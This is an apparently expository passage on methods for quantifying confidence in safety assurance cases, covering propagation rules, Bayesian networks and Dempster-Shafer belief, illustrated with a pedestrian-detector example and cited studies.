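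Other confirmation measures require different judgements. One, which goes back to John Maynard Keynes, compares belief in the claim before and after seeing the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, expect the measures to agree when evidence is strong, but see some benefit in asking assessors the question in more than one way. They do not insist on numbers at this stage and accept "low", "medium" and "high".

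They also use Keynes's measure to show why a second item of evidence should differ from the first. The second item adds most when it would be unlikely given the first item alone, but likely if the claim were also true. After thousands of successful replays of road recordings, another success would be expected even if the detector had a flaw that the recordings cannot reveal. Success on a test track would be more informative.

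Assessors use Good's measure to decide whether the evidence belongs in the argument. Once the evidence passes this test, the leaf's belief value is the posterior probability P(C | E), the probability of the claim given the evidence, and the assessor carries this value upwards. For assumptions, experts estimate the probability directly. Assessors can leave residual doubts out of the calculation because they have already judged them negligible, or give each one a value for the belief that it will have no effect.

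### Sideclaims and the strength of the inference

All the rules treat the sideclaim the same way. The parent follows when the subclaims and the sideclaim are all true, and the probability that a subclaim and a sideclaim are both true is the probability of the sideclaim times the probability of the subclaim given the sideclaim. Usually the sideclaim's truth doesn't affect the subclaim's probability, so the assessor can multiply the two claims' unconditional belief values. An assessor who thinks the inference itself is slightly weak can multiply by a further factor. With 0.8 for the subclaim, 0.9 for the sideclaim and 0.95 for the inference, the parent's belief value is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684.

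This multiplication treats the parent claim as false whenever the sideclaim is false. That is conservative, since the parent claim can be true even when the argument for it fails.

### Six rules applied to the pedestrian detector

In the detector example, the parent needs both subclaims in reading A (day and night), while either is enough in reading B (track trials and replayed recordings). Leaving out sideclaims, the rules give these values for subclaims believed at 0.9 and 0.7:

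| Rule | Calculation | Parent | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.60 | Reading A, dependence unknown |
| Product | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 | Reading A, subclaims independent |
| Conditional chain | 0.9 × 0.75 | 0.675 | Reading A, if belief about night is 0.75 given success by day |
| Average | (0.9 + 0.7) ÷ 2 | 0.80 | Neither reading, if 0.9 and 0.7 are the chances that the subclaims are true |
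| Maximum | larger of 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.90 | Reading B, dependence unknown |
| Product of doubts | 1 − (0.1 × 0.3) | 0.97 | Reading B, doubts independent |

**Sum of doubts** follows from the requirement that argument steps be deductive. In such a step, true subclaims guarantee a true parent, so the parent can be false only if at least one subclaim is false. The probability of that is at most the sum of the doubts in the subclaims. With doubts of 0.1 and 0.3, doubt in the parent is at most 0.4, however the subclaims depend on each other.

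The **product** is the probability that all the subclaims are true if they are independent. When doubts are small, the sum-of-doubts rule gives nearly the same result. Bloomfield and Rushby calculated both for a step with five subclaims and a sideclaim. Both rules gave 0.94 when every value was 0.99, but when every value was 0.95, the product gave 0.74 and the sum of doubts gave 0.70.

The **conditional chain** drops the independence assumption. The assessor estimates how likely the first subclaim is, then how likely the second is given the first, and so on, and multiplies these probabilities. A detector that works well by day is more likely to work well at night, so the assessor might raise the second factor from 0.7 to 0.75. The result is exact if the judgements are right. The rule is most natural when the subclaims describe events in sequence, as in a frontier-AI argument that a developer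 will detect a new kind of cyberattack, revise the safety case and then withdraw the model. For more complex dependence, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of conditional probabilities.

The rules for reading B start from a different picture. Imagine all the ways in which the parent claim could be false as a rectangle, with more area for the likelier ones. Each subclaim eliminates part of the rectangle, and belief in the parent is the area that at least one of them eliminates. This is the sum of the two areas minus their overlap, which would otherwise count twice:

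belief(parent) = belief(A) + belief(B) − overlap

If the two methods are independent, the second eliminates the same share of what the first missed as of the whole, so the overlap is the product of the two areas. The formula then simplifies to the **product of doubts**. If the smaller area lies inside the larger one, the method with the smaller area adds nothing and the formula gives the **maximum**.

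Bloomfield and Rushby's logical check still requires both lines of argument, so a writer cannot rely on one when the other fails, even though the sum is the usual formula for "A or B".

### Testing together with static analysis

Their example of the product of doubts is a claim that a program contains no unreachable code, which is code that can never run in normal use but might become active through a fault. Testing supports the claim at 95%, and static analysis, which uses tools to examine the code without running it, supports the claim at 90%. The doubts are therefore 5% and 10%. Their product is 0.5%, so belief in the parent claim is 99.5%.

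The step also needs a sideclaim that the two methods are different enough to fail independently. If belief in the sideclaim is 90%, multiplying gives about 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is weak, but the calculated value is actually lower than the 95% from testing alone, even though nobody has found anything wrong with the tests.

This happens because the calculation treats belief in the parent claim as zero when the sideclaim is false. If static analysis only repeated what testing had already shown in those cases, belief in the parent would still be 95%, and the overall value would be 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%. So 89.5% is a safe minimum, but a poor guide to whether the static analysis was worth doing.

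If two methods leave doubts of 5% and 10%, their joint doubt is 0.5% if they are independent and up to 5%, ten times as much, if they share their blind spots. The possible range of belief is wider for weaker subclaims. For two subclaims at 49%, multiplying the doubts gives a belief of 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

### What follows when dependence is unknown

These ranges come from the Fréchet bounds, which give the lowest and highest probabilities that are possible when an assessor knows how likely each claim is but nothing about how they depend on each other. For two claims with belief values a and b:

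- the probability that both are true lies between a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b
- the probability that at least one is true lies between the larger of a and b and a + b (or one, if that is greater)

For the detector, the bounds are 0.60 and 0.70 in reading A, and 0.90 and 1 in reading B. The sum-of-doubts rule gives the lower bound for "both", and the maximum gives the lower bound for "at least one". An assessor who knows only how the subclaims support the parent can use these two rules without assuming anything about dependence. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying the alternatives and investigating further if the choice makes an important difference.

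The bounds also show that misreading the argument is much more serious than misjudging dependence. Assumptions about dependence can only move the detector's value within the range for its reading, and the ranges for the two readings do not overlap.

### The weighted average

The weighted average needs more care. Bloomfield and Rushby use it when the subclaims cover separate partitions, such as different hazards, components or operating conditions. Their example has two hazards, which need three partitions because both hazards could occur together:

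| Partition | Share of the total concern | Belief within the partition | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard 1 alone | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Hazard 2 alone | 30% | 95% | 28.5% |
| Everything else | 10% | 80% | 8% |

The contributions add up to 90.5%. A sideclaim that the partitions are separate and complete, believed at 99%, reduces this to 89.6%.

Day and night also look like partitions, so the rule seems to fit reading A. Equal weights then give 0.80, which is above the upper limit of 0.70 for that reading. The hazard example is odd in the same way, since 90.5% is higher than the 80% for the last partition.

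The rules give different results because the numbers have a different meaning in this one. Bloomfield and Rushby define belief within a partition as the share of that partition's concern that the evidence has eliminated, and mark it with a prime to distinguish it from ordinary belief. Suppose that half of the concern about the detector is about day and half about night, and the evidence eliminates 90% of the first half and 70% of the second. The remaining doubt is 0.05 about day and 0.15 about night, or 0.20 in total, so belief in the parent is 0.80. The ordinary belief values of the two subclaims are 0.95 and 0.85. Applying the sum of doubts to those values also gives 0.80, so the two rules agree once the values are converted to ordinary belief.

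If an expert says the detector is 70% likely to stay within the limit at night, an assessor should therefore not put that figure into a weighted average. If half of all journeys are at night, the average would be correct for a different claim, that the detector stays within the limit in the lighting conditions of a randomly chosen journey. That claim gives little assurance to a pedestrian who walks only at night.

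Bloomfield and Rushby compare all their formulas for a step with three subclaims valued at 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| Rule | Calculation | Parent | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 | None about dependence |
| Product | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 | Independent subclaims |
| Maximum | largest of the three | 0.9 | Complete overlap |
| Product of doubts | 1 − (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2) | 0.997 | Independent doubts |
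| Arithmetic mean | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) ÷ 3 | 0.85 | Separate partitions of equal weight |
| Weighted average | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.85 | 0.86 (printed as 0.865) | Separate partitions of unequal weight |
| Conditional chain | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | Each subclaim builds on the ones before |

The weighted average is printed as 0.865, but its terms add up to 0.86. Swapping two of the weights, so that 0.85 is weighted by 0.3 and 0.8 by 0.2, gives 0.865. The two rows for averages start from different beliefs than the other rows, because Bloomfield and Rushby reinterpret the three numbers there as beliefs within partitions.

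### Why values sank with every layer

Bloomfield and Rushby used to apply the product or the sum of doubts to every step. In September 2024, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues still favoured the sum of doubts in *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance*. Bloomfield and Rushby dropped both rules as defaults in 2025.

Belief falls quickly when steps are stacked. Bloomfield and Rushby considered a step with three subclaims and a sideclaim, all believed at 0.99. The product gives the parent 0.96. If four such parents support the next step up, its parent gets 0.85. With rounding at each level, the third level gets 0.52 and the fourth about 0.07. With the sum of doubts, belief at the fourth level is zero. Under either method, a large case would appear almost worthless even if all its evidence were excellent.

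Under the product rule, belief in the top claim is the product of all the leaf values, and under the sum of doubts, doubt in the top claim is the sum of all the leaf doubts, up to a maximum of one. Rearranging the steps of the argument therefore does not change either result, as long as the leaves and their values stay the same. In practice, though, a better argument may call for different evidence or justify more belief in the same evidence, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby at first defended the rules as a way to compare arguments. Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, repeated Bloomfield and Rushby's warning that the absolute values mean little higher up in the argument and are useful only for comparison.

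The low numbers are mathematically correct. The fourth level rests on 256 leaves, and if each independently has a 1% chance of being false, at least one probably is. But the top claim can still be true. One flawed test report does not make a car dangerous, and engineers often design systems to tolerate individual faults. The product estimates the chance that everything in the argument is true, so it is a lower limit on belief in the top claim, and that belief may be much higher.

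The newer rules avoid much of the decline. If the three subclaims in the same example are partitions of equal weight, their average stays at 0.99 and only the sideclaim lowers the parent's value, to 0.98. Repeating this over four levels gives 0.85 instead of 0.07. The difference comes entirely from how the assessor interprets the subclaims, so a writer who wants a high number has a reason to choose the interpretation that gives one. Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend the product and the sum of doubts as supplementary checks, because both are very sensitive to one weak subclaim or a large number of subclaims.

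### From belief to risk

A decision about whether to use a system depends on how much harm it may cause, and a belief value alone does not answer that. Bloomfield and Rushby connect the two with a formula for overall risk:

R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

By the law of total probability, the overall risk is P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok), where P(ok) is the belief that the assurance argument is correct, R(ok) is the risk if it is, and R(not ok) is the risk if it is not. This justifies multiplying a belief value by a failure rate.

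For the detector, R(ok) can be the limit in the parent claim, 1 miss in 10,000 pedestrians. The assessor also has to estimate the miss rate if the claim is false. Suppose that it would be 1 in 100:

| Belief in the claim | Miss rate if true | Miss rate if false | Overall misses per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 4.0 |
| 0.97 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 2.0 |
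| 0.63 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 37.6 |

In the first row, three of the four expected misses come from the 3% chance that the claim is false. Making the claim ten times as strict, with the same belief in it, removes less than one miss, while raising belief from 0.97 to 0.99 removes two. The last row uses the product rule's value for reading A, and almost all of the risk there comes from doubt about the claim.

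*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the same formula to examine estimates of very unlikely catastrophes. Suppose that a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues argue that although a flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower, nearly any alternative to an estimate so close to zero is higher. A second, independent argument would help, because the chance that both arguments are flawed is the product of two small probabilities.

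R(not ok) is the hardest term to estimate, since nobody knows how bad a system is when the argument about it is wrong. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) derives a bound from the worst assumption, that the system then fails every time. If y is the claimed failure rate and x is the doubt in that claim, the overall chance of failure is at most x + y − xy. An expert who is 99% confident that a system fails at most 5 times in 10,000 demands can then be sure only that its chance of failing on a demand is below about 105 in 10,000, nearly all of which comes from the 1% doubt.

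In the early 1990s, experts assessing the software that would shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain could not agree that the evidence supported a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 demands. The regulators eventually accepted the system on the basis of a rate of 1 in 1,000. Part of the informal reasoning seems to have been that anyone reasonably confident in the stronger claim could treat the weaker one as certain. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, calculated that under the worst assumption this reasoning requires 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim.

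They also asked 12 experts to judge the failure rate of a safety system. Three had serious doubts and gave very high rates. The other nine were about 90% confident that the system failed less than once in 100 demands. Yet their average estimate was 1 in 100, because the small chance of a much worse rate raised the average.

A system that always fails would fail the first test, so a few tests can quickly rule out the worst possibilities. In the example from Bishop and colleagues, 50 demands without a failure reduce the limit from 105 in 10,000 to less than 6 in 10,000. This reduction holds only if the tests represent real use and every failure is recognised.

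When the top claim is that a system has no faults that could cause a critical failure, R(ok) is zero. Suppose tests show a failure rate of at most 1 in 100 demands even if the system has such faults. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that 90% belief in the top claim then lowers the overall rate to at most 1 in 1,000, which would take far more testing to show without that belief. The belief also implies at least a 90% chance of no critical failure over any number of demands, since a system without such faults never has one. But if regulators approved ten types of aircraft at that level of belief, they should expect one type to have a critical fault.

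## Bayesian networks and dependent claims

A Bayesian network represents dependencies between uncertain things as a diagram with probability tables. Each node stands for one of these things and has a fixed set of possible values, often just "true" and "false". An arrow from one node to another means that the second node's probabilities depend on the first node's value, and the arrows may not form a loop. Each node has a conditional probability table, which lists its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Diemert traces the technique to the computer scientist Judea Pearl in 1988. The technique suits argument steps whose subclaims depend on each other in ways that a simple rule, such as multiplying their belief values, cannot express.

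### A network for day and night

In reading A of the detector example, the parent claim needs both the daytime subclaim (believed at 0.9) and the night-time one (0.7). The smallest network that connects the two has an arrow from day to night. An assessor might fill in the table for night like this:

| Within the limit by day? | Chance of staying within the limit at night |
|---|---|
| True | 0.75 |
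| False | 0.25 |

Belief in the night-time subclaim is still 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. Belief that both subclaims are true is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, the same as in the conditional chain. The network can also update beliefs against the direction of the arrow. Learning that the detector succeeds at night would raise belief in its daytime performance from 0.9 to 0.675 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.96, while learning that it fails at night would lower that belief to 0.75.

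In a larger network, the probability of any complete set of values is the product of one entry from each node's table:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | inputs of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | inputs of Xₙ)

A node's inputs are the nodes with arrows into it, so leaving out an arrow is an assumption. If nothing connects the day and night subclaims, the formula treats them as independent and multiplies their values, 0.9 and 0.7.

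The tables grow quickly. A claim with ten true-or-false subclaims needs a table with 1,024 rows, far more than anyone could estimate with care.

### Link weights and leakage

In *The Application of Bayesian Belief Networks to Assurance Case Preparation*, Hobbs and Lloyd (2012) present a method that generates each conditional probability table from a few settings. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, count two settings per argument step plus one for each support, so a claim with ten subclaims needs 12.

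The assessor first chooses between NoisyAND, for a parent claim that needs its supports jointly, and NoisyOR, for supports that each count separately. The other settings have a different meaning in each case:

| Setting | NoisyAND | NoisyOR |
|---|---|---|
| Link weight (w), one for each support | Share of belief in the parent that is lost if only this support is false | Belief that the parent gains if only this support is true |
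| Leakage (k), one for the step | Belief that the parent is false even if every support is true | Belief that the parent is true even if every support is false |

One of the method's inventors suggested that Diemert choose a claim's NoisyAND weight by asking how much belief in the parent would fall if that claim were false but everything else were perfect.

Each row of the table assigns every support a value x, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Belief in the parent for that row is:

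NoisyAND: (1 − k) × (1 − w₁)^(1 − x₁) × … × (1 − wₙ)^(1 − xₙ)

NoisyOR: 1 − (1 − k) × (1 − w₁)^x₁ × … × (1 − wₙ)^xₙ

The exponents switch factors on and off, so only false supports lower the NoisyAND value and only true supports raise the NoisyOR value.

Diemert works through NoisyAND for a weather forecast, with a leakage of 0.2. One support has a belief value of 0.7 and a weight of 0.3, and the other has a belief value of 0.9 and a weight of 0.8. These happen to be the belief values for the detector at night and by day, so the same settings give this table:

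| Night | Day | Belief in the parent | Chance of this row | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.11 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.003 |
| False | True | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.151 |
| True | False | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.011 |
| True | True | 0.80 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.504 |

The contributions add up to 0.67. With full weights of 1 and no leakage, belief in the parent is zero in the first three rows and one in the last, so the result is 0.63, the same as the product rule gives. The "chance of this row" column multiplies the two belief values, so the method assumes the supports are independent even though it uses a Bayesian network.

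Belief in the parent must lie between 0.60 and 0.70 in reading A, and the value of 0.67 falls in that range only because two mistakes roughly cancel out. With a weight of 0.3 on the night-time subclaim, knowing that a detector fails at night would still leave 70% of the belief that it works in all lighting conditions. If belief in the night-time subclaim were zero, the method would still return 0.52 for a parent claim that is certainly false. Without the leakage, the original inputs would give 0.84, well above the upper limit. Reading A therefore needs full weights. Lower weights make more sense in the weather example, where the supports are historical records and a forecasting model, because the temperature can drop below zero even if the records are poor.

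In reading B, where either test method is enough, NoisyOR with full weights and no leakage gives 0.97, the same as the product of doubts. Lower weights are useful when a result can be correct and still prove little. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, give the example of an algorithm with two kinds of evidence. Their belief that the test results are right is 90%, but they give the results a weight of only 17% because no finite amount of testing is likely to cover everything the algorithm can do. A formal proof has full weight but only 50% belief, since no expert has fully reviewed it.

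Without leakage, belief that the algorithm is correct is 0.58. Removing all doubt about the test records would raise it only to 0.59, whereas raising belief in the proof to 0.90 would raise it to 0.92. The engineers should therefore get the proof reviewed. Such a comparison is called sensitivity analysis, and its result depends less on the exact inputs than the final belief value does.

According to *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019), the operating system maker BlackBerry QNX prepared two versions of each assurance case between 2010 and 2016, one in GSN for outside auditors and one as a Bayesian network to convince its own safety engineers. For its 2018 certification, the company dropped the network and asked engineers to look for reasons to doubt the argument. They found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. For example, programmers had always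 confirmed that they published the results of an automatic code check with each change, but when asked to think of an exception, some said that colleagues did not always repeat the check after revising the code. A network could not have revealed this, because its inputs came from people who had been asked to confirm the practice, not to think of exceptions.

### A network drawn by hand

Bayesian networks are more useful when they include dependencies that the argument leaves out. Bloomfield and Rushby add such dependencies for the claim that software is correct because it passed its tests. Developers use the same specification to build the software and to derive the oracle for judging test results. A mistake in the specification can therefore cause the same error in both, and the faulty software will pass its tests.

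The network has arrows from the specification to the system and the oracle, and from the system and the oracle to the test result. Another node represents whether the specification is testable, meaning that tests derived from it are likely to reveal whether it is correct.

| Node | Probability |
|---|---|
| Specification correct | 99% |
| Specification testable | 95% if it is correct, 20% if not |
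| System correct | 99% if the specification is correct, 50% if not |
| Oracle correct, given a correct specification | 99% if the specification is testable, 70% if not |
| Oracle correct, given an incorrect specification | 2% if the specification is testable, 1% if not |
| Tests passed, given a correct system | 100% with a correct oracle, 50% with a bad one |
| Tests passed, given an incorrect system | 5% with a correct oracle, 30% with a bad one |

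Bloomfield and Rushby report that an incorrect system has a 33.07% chance of passing its tests. If developers start testing only when they have a testable specification, that chance falls to 13.33%, while a correct system's chance of passing rises from 98.53% to 99.45%. A pass is then about 7.5 times as likely from a correct system as from an incorrect one, up from about 3 times.

These results do not match the last entry in the table. They follow only if an incorrect system passes with a bad oracle about 86% of the time, instead of the printed 30%. With 30%, the chance that an incorrect system passes falls from 13.7% to 7.6%. Requiring a testable specification helps with either figure, but the original problem is much less serious with 30%.

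The danger comes from the shared specification. The oracle is bad in about 3% of all cases, but in about 35% of cases where the system is incorrect, which is when a good oracle matters most. If the oracle's quality were independent of the system's, an incorrect system would pass only about 8% of the time, even with the 86% entry.

A belief value for the top claim would not reveal this weakness. In the network, belief that the system is correct is 99.49% after a pass, but it was already 98.5% before any tests. Bloomfield and Rushby also assess the same argument with their averaging rule, which gives 96% for the top claim, or 98% when evidence about the oracle replaces an assumption. Neither value measures how often the tests would pass an incorrect system. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that similar reasoning may underlie parts of DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software. Its 71 objectives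 for the most critical software include ensuring that engineers can verify each detailed requirement.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the inputs as "plucked from the air," so the percentages are not evidence about real testing. They value the exercise because it makes assessors think about how the parts affect each other.

### Networks generated from the argument

Drawing a network by hand for every step of a large case would be a lot of work, so several researchers have tried to derive networks from the argument itself. In *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases*, Denney, Pai and Habli demonstrate a network for the claim that the autopilot of an experimental NASA drone correctly calculates the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. The claim depends on a sensor, a specification and a computer-checked proof about the code.

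Each node in their network has five levels of confidence, from very low (below 0.2) to very high (0.8 or more). The assessor gives each leaf a probability distribution over these levels, for example one centred on 0.9 for a calibration experiment. The distribution for a higher claim is centred on a weighted average of the nodes that feed into it. Statistical results and expert opinion can therefore enter the same calculation, and a reviewer can see and challenge a source that has received too much confidence. Denney and colleagues call building the network from the argument and a list of its uncertainties "potentially automatable", but they ask whether its assumptions of conditional independence are valid. Two nodes are conditionally independent if, once a third is known, neither gives any more information about the other. In the oracle model, the system and the oracle are conditionally independent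 once the specification is known.

Bloomfield and Rushby object that a network copied from an argument cannot contain dependencies that are missing from the argument. In the argument about software testing, the specification and the oracle separately support the top claim. A copied network has an arrow from each towards that claim but none from the specification to the oracle, so it omits the connection that makes the tests unreliable. They conclude that such a network has the complexity of the Bayesian method without its main advantage, and that building a good one takes "a creative act".

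They make the same criticism of Zhao and colleagues, who rewrite each argument step in Toulmin's form and then apply a standard network pattern. In one of that method's examples, belief in the top claim barely changes when belief in the list of hazards falls sharply. The objection has limits, because if the diagram shows one report supporting two claims, a network copied from the diagram can include that shared dependence.

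*A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) gives the most developed defence of automatically translating GSN arguments into Bayesian networks. The method first requires the argument to meet stricter rules. Every strategy needs a justification, and every use of evidence needs a link to a claim that addresses a possible source of doubt about the evidence, such as a faulty testing tool. Each part of the argument then becomes a node in the network. The probability table for a parent claim gives it a probability of one if all its supports and the inference rule hold, and zero otherwise.

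Nešić and colleagues chose the zeros deliberately. They think nobody can reliably estimate how likely a conclusion is when one of its premises is false, and link weights below 1 require that estimate. They also argue that an argument should leave out any premise its conclusion doesn't need. They intend the result as a lower limit on belief in the top claim. This approach suits reading A of the detector example but not reading B, where the same table would give 0.63 even though one successful test method is enough.

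They also assume that premises are independent given the evidence, because most published safety arguments treat them this way and because standards and notations either forbid dependencies or never use them. But how people write arguments doesn't show how systems fail. The assumption also weakens the promised lower limit. In reading A the method gives 0.63, but the true value can be as low as 0.60 if the dependence between day and night is unfavourable.

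Different assessors can repeat the procedure from Nešić and colleagues, its checks expose unstated inference rules, and ordinary Bayesian-network software can carry out its calculations. The results are also highly sensitive to missing evidence. In their test case, belief in safety was 0.81 with two hazards and 0.56 with twenty, but it fell to 0.057 when the evidence about one of the twenty was missing. The results of several earlier methods had hardly changed when such evidence was missing.

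Some dependencies missing from the argument are recorded elsewhere. Hobbs and colleagues began their work after engineers discovered that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. The safety case had already been issued, and the discovery cast doubt on results in many separate branches. They tag each item of evidence with the people and equipment behind it and its submission and approval dates. A program can then lower belief in every item that shares an affected tag and recalculate belief in the top claim.

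They tried this on a realistic but artificial case for a train control system, with 105 nodes. The program flagged a reviewer who had approved a 29-page report within three hours. The same person had approved almost all the verification reports, and casting doubt on those approvals cut confidence in the top claim by 67.68%. Adding the tags by hand was tedious, but companies already keep most of this information in their document systems. A careless reviewer could still avoid detection by waiting a few days before approving a report unread. The program also finds only the kinds of connection that someone has chosen to tag, so it would miss the problem with the oracle unless the tags named the specification behind each item.

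## Keeping belief, disbelief and uncertainty apart

A probability of 0.5 can describe two different states of knowledge. Suppose one assessor has read ten reports on the pedestrian detector's night-time performance, five favourable and five unfavourable, and another has read none. Both might give the claim a belief value of 0.5, and a Bayesian network would treat the two values identically. Yet the first assessor should find out why the reports differ, while the second needs some reports to read. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) point out in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* that a number does not show how it was chosen, and that propagation does not preserve the strength of the knowledge behind it.

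Several methods therefore replace the single number with three that add up to one. Belief is support for the claim being true, disbelief is support for its being false, and uncertainty is the remainder, which the assessor has assigned to neither. The first assessor would divide most of the total equally between belief and disbelief, while the second would assign the whole total to uncertainty. Doubt, defined earlier as one minus belief, is the sum of disbelief and uncertainty.

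### Dempster-Shafer theory

The oldest of these methods use a theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. An assessor divides a total mass of one among sets of possibilities. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a signal light seen through noisy sensors. Suppose the assessor puts 0.5 on red, 0.3 on "red or yellow" and 0.2 on "any of the three colours". Belief in a set is the total mass on that set and its subsets, so belief in "red or yellow" is 0.8. The plausibility of a set is one minus the belief in everything outside it, so green has a plausibility of 0.2 even though belief in green is zero.

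A claim in an assurance case is either true or false. The assessor can put mass on "true" (belief), "false" (disbelief) or "either" (uncertainty). Plausibility is belief plus uncertainty, the highest value belief could reach if all the missing evidence were favourable.

Dempster's rule combines two independent sources of evidence about the same claim. It multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other and assigns each product to whatever the two sets have in common. In reading B of the detector example, track trials and replayed recordings each support the same parent claim. With belief of 0.9 and 0.7, and the rest as uncertainty, the products are:

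| | Recordings: true (0.7) | Recordings: either (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials: true (0.9) | True: 0.63 | True: 0.27 |
| Trials: either (0.1) | True: 0.07 | Either: 0.03 |

Belief in the parent claim is 0.97, the same figure as the product of doubts gives. Here, though, the remaining 0.03 is uncertainty that neither test method has resolved, and none of it counts as evidence that the detector fails.

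If one source supports "true" and the other "false", the two sets have nothing in common. Dempster's rule discards the products of such pairs, whose sum measures the conflict between the sources, and scales up the rest to add up to one. For the detector, if the missing 0.1 and 0.3 were disbelief instead of uncertainty, the conflict would be 0.34 and belief in the parent would be 0.63 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.95. An assessor therefore has to decide whether the missing part is disbelief or uncertainty before combining the values.

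*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaâniche, 2015) allows belief and uncertainty, but never disbelief, at the leaves of an argument. The detector's values here follow the same convention. It is adequate for a case with only supporting evidence, but it gives the assessor no way to record a failed test.

### Decision and confidence

Few engineers think in masses. Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, ask assessors for two verbal judgements instead. The decision is whether the evidence favours accepting the statement, on a scale of "rejectable", "opposable", "tolerable" and "acceptable", which correspond to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The confidence is how close the available evidence comes to settling that decision. It has six levels from "lack of confidence" (0) to "for sure" (1), in steps of 0.2. The conversion is:

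belief = confidence × decision

disbelief = confidence × (1 − decision)

uncertainty = 1 − confidence

In one of Cyra and Górski's examples, a medical device meets most requirements of a European directive but fails a significant one, and the evidence is substantial but incomplete. The verdict is "with high confidence opposable". High confidence has the value 0.6 and opposable has the value 1/3, which gives belief of 0.2, disbelief of 0.4 and uncertainty of 0.4. With no confidence, every decision gives the same result, in which uncertainty is 1. The levels were evenly spaced at first, but they adjusted the spacing after a survey.

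They distinguish four kinds of argument, and the writer of the case has to say which kind each step is:

| Kind of argument | Belief in the parent | Disbelief in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary and sufficient | Product of the beliefs | Rises if any support is doubtful or false: one minus the product of the plausibilities |
| Sufficient only | Product of the beliefs | Always zero |
| Complementary | Weighted average of the beliefs | Weighted average of the disbeliefs |
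| Alternative | A variant of Dempster's rule | The same variant |

The first three kinds multiply the result by belief in the warrant, the rule that justifies the step, which reduces the result. The table's description of the first kind should add that plausibility falls only when there is disbelief. Uncertainty alone about a support never creates disbelief in the parent.

The rules for single probabilities do not distinguish between the first two kinds. Cyra and Górski's example is a health service that collects measurements from patients' devices. If the measurements are valid only if both the devices and the transmission channels are reliable, an unreliable channel is a reason to reject them. Conformity with the European directive also supports the measurements, but a device without it may still measure perfectly, so a lack of conformity is not a reason to reject them.

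The variant for alternative arguments, which comes from Ronald Yager, moves conflict into uncertainty instead of discarding it. Cyra and Górski write that two equally confident but opposed arguments would leave a "lack of confidence". On their evenly spaced scale, this is true only when both arguments are "for sure". Two opposed arguments at "high confidence" give belief and disbelief of 0.24 each, and the total of 0.48 is closer to "low confidence".

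### Direct and reverse rules

A group in Toulouse adopted the two scales in *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments* (2017) and later gave the formulas a logical basis. In *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024) write each argument step as logical expressions, assign masses to those expressions, and derive the propagation formula from them. Experts supply the inputs as decisions and levels of confidence.

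The expressions are of two sorts. A direct rule states that if the premise is true, the conclusion is true. A reverse rule states that if the premise is false, the conclusion is false. Each has its own mass, so an assessor can believe one and be completely uncertain about the other. For a single premise the result is:

belief in conclusion = belief in premise × belief in direct rule

disbelief in conclusion = disbelief in premise × belief in reverse rule

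Everything else is uncertainty. The four argument types differ in which rules they contain:

| Type | Direct rules | Reverse rules |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The one premise establishes the conclusion | Its failure refutes the conclusion |
| Conjunctive | All premises together establish it | Any failure refutes it |
| Disjunctive | Each premise alone establishes it | Only the failure of all refutes it |
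| Hybrid | Each gives some support alone, and together they give more | Each failure counts against it, and joint failure counts for more |

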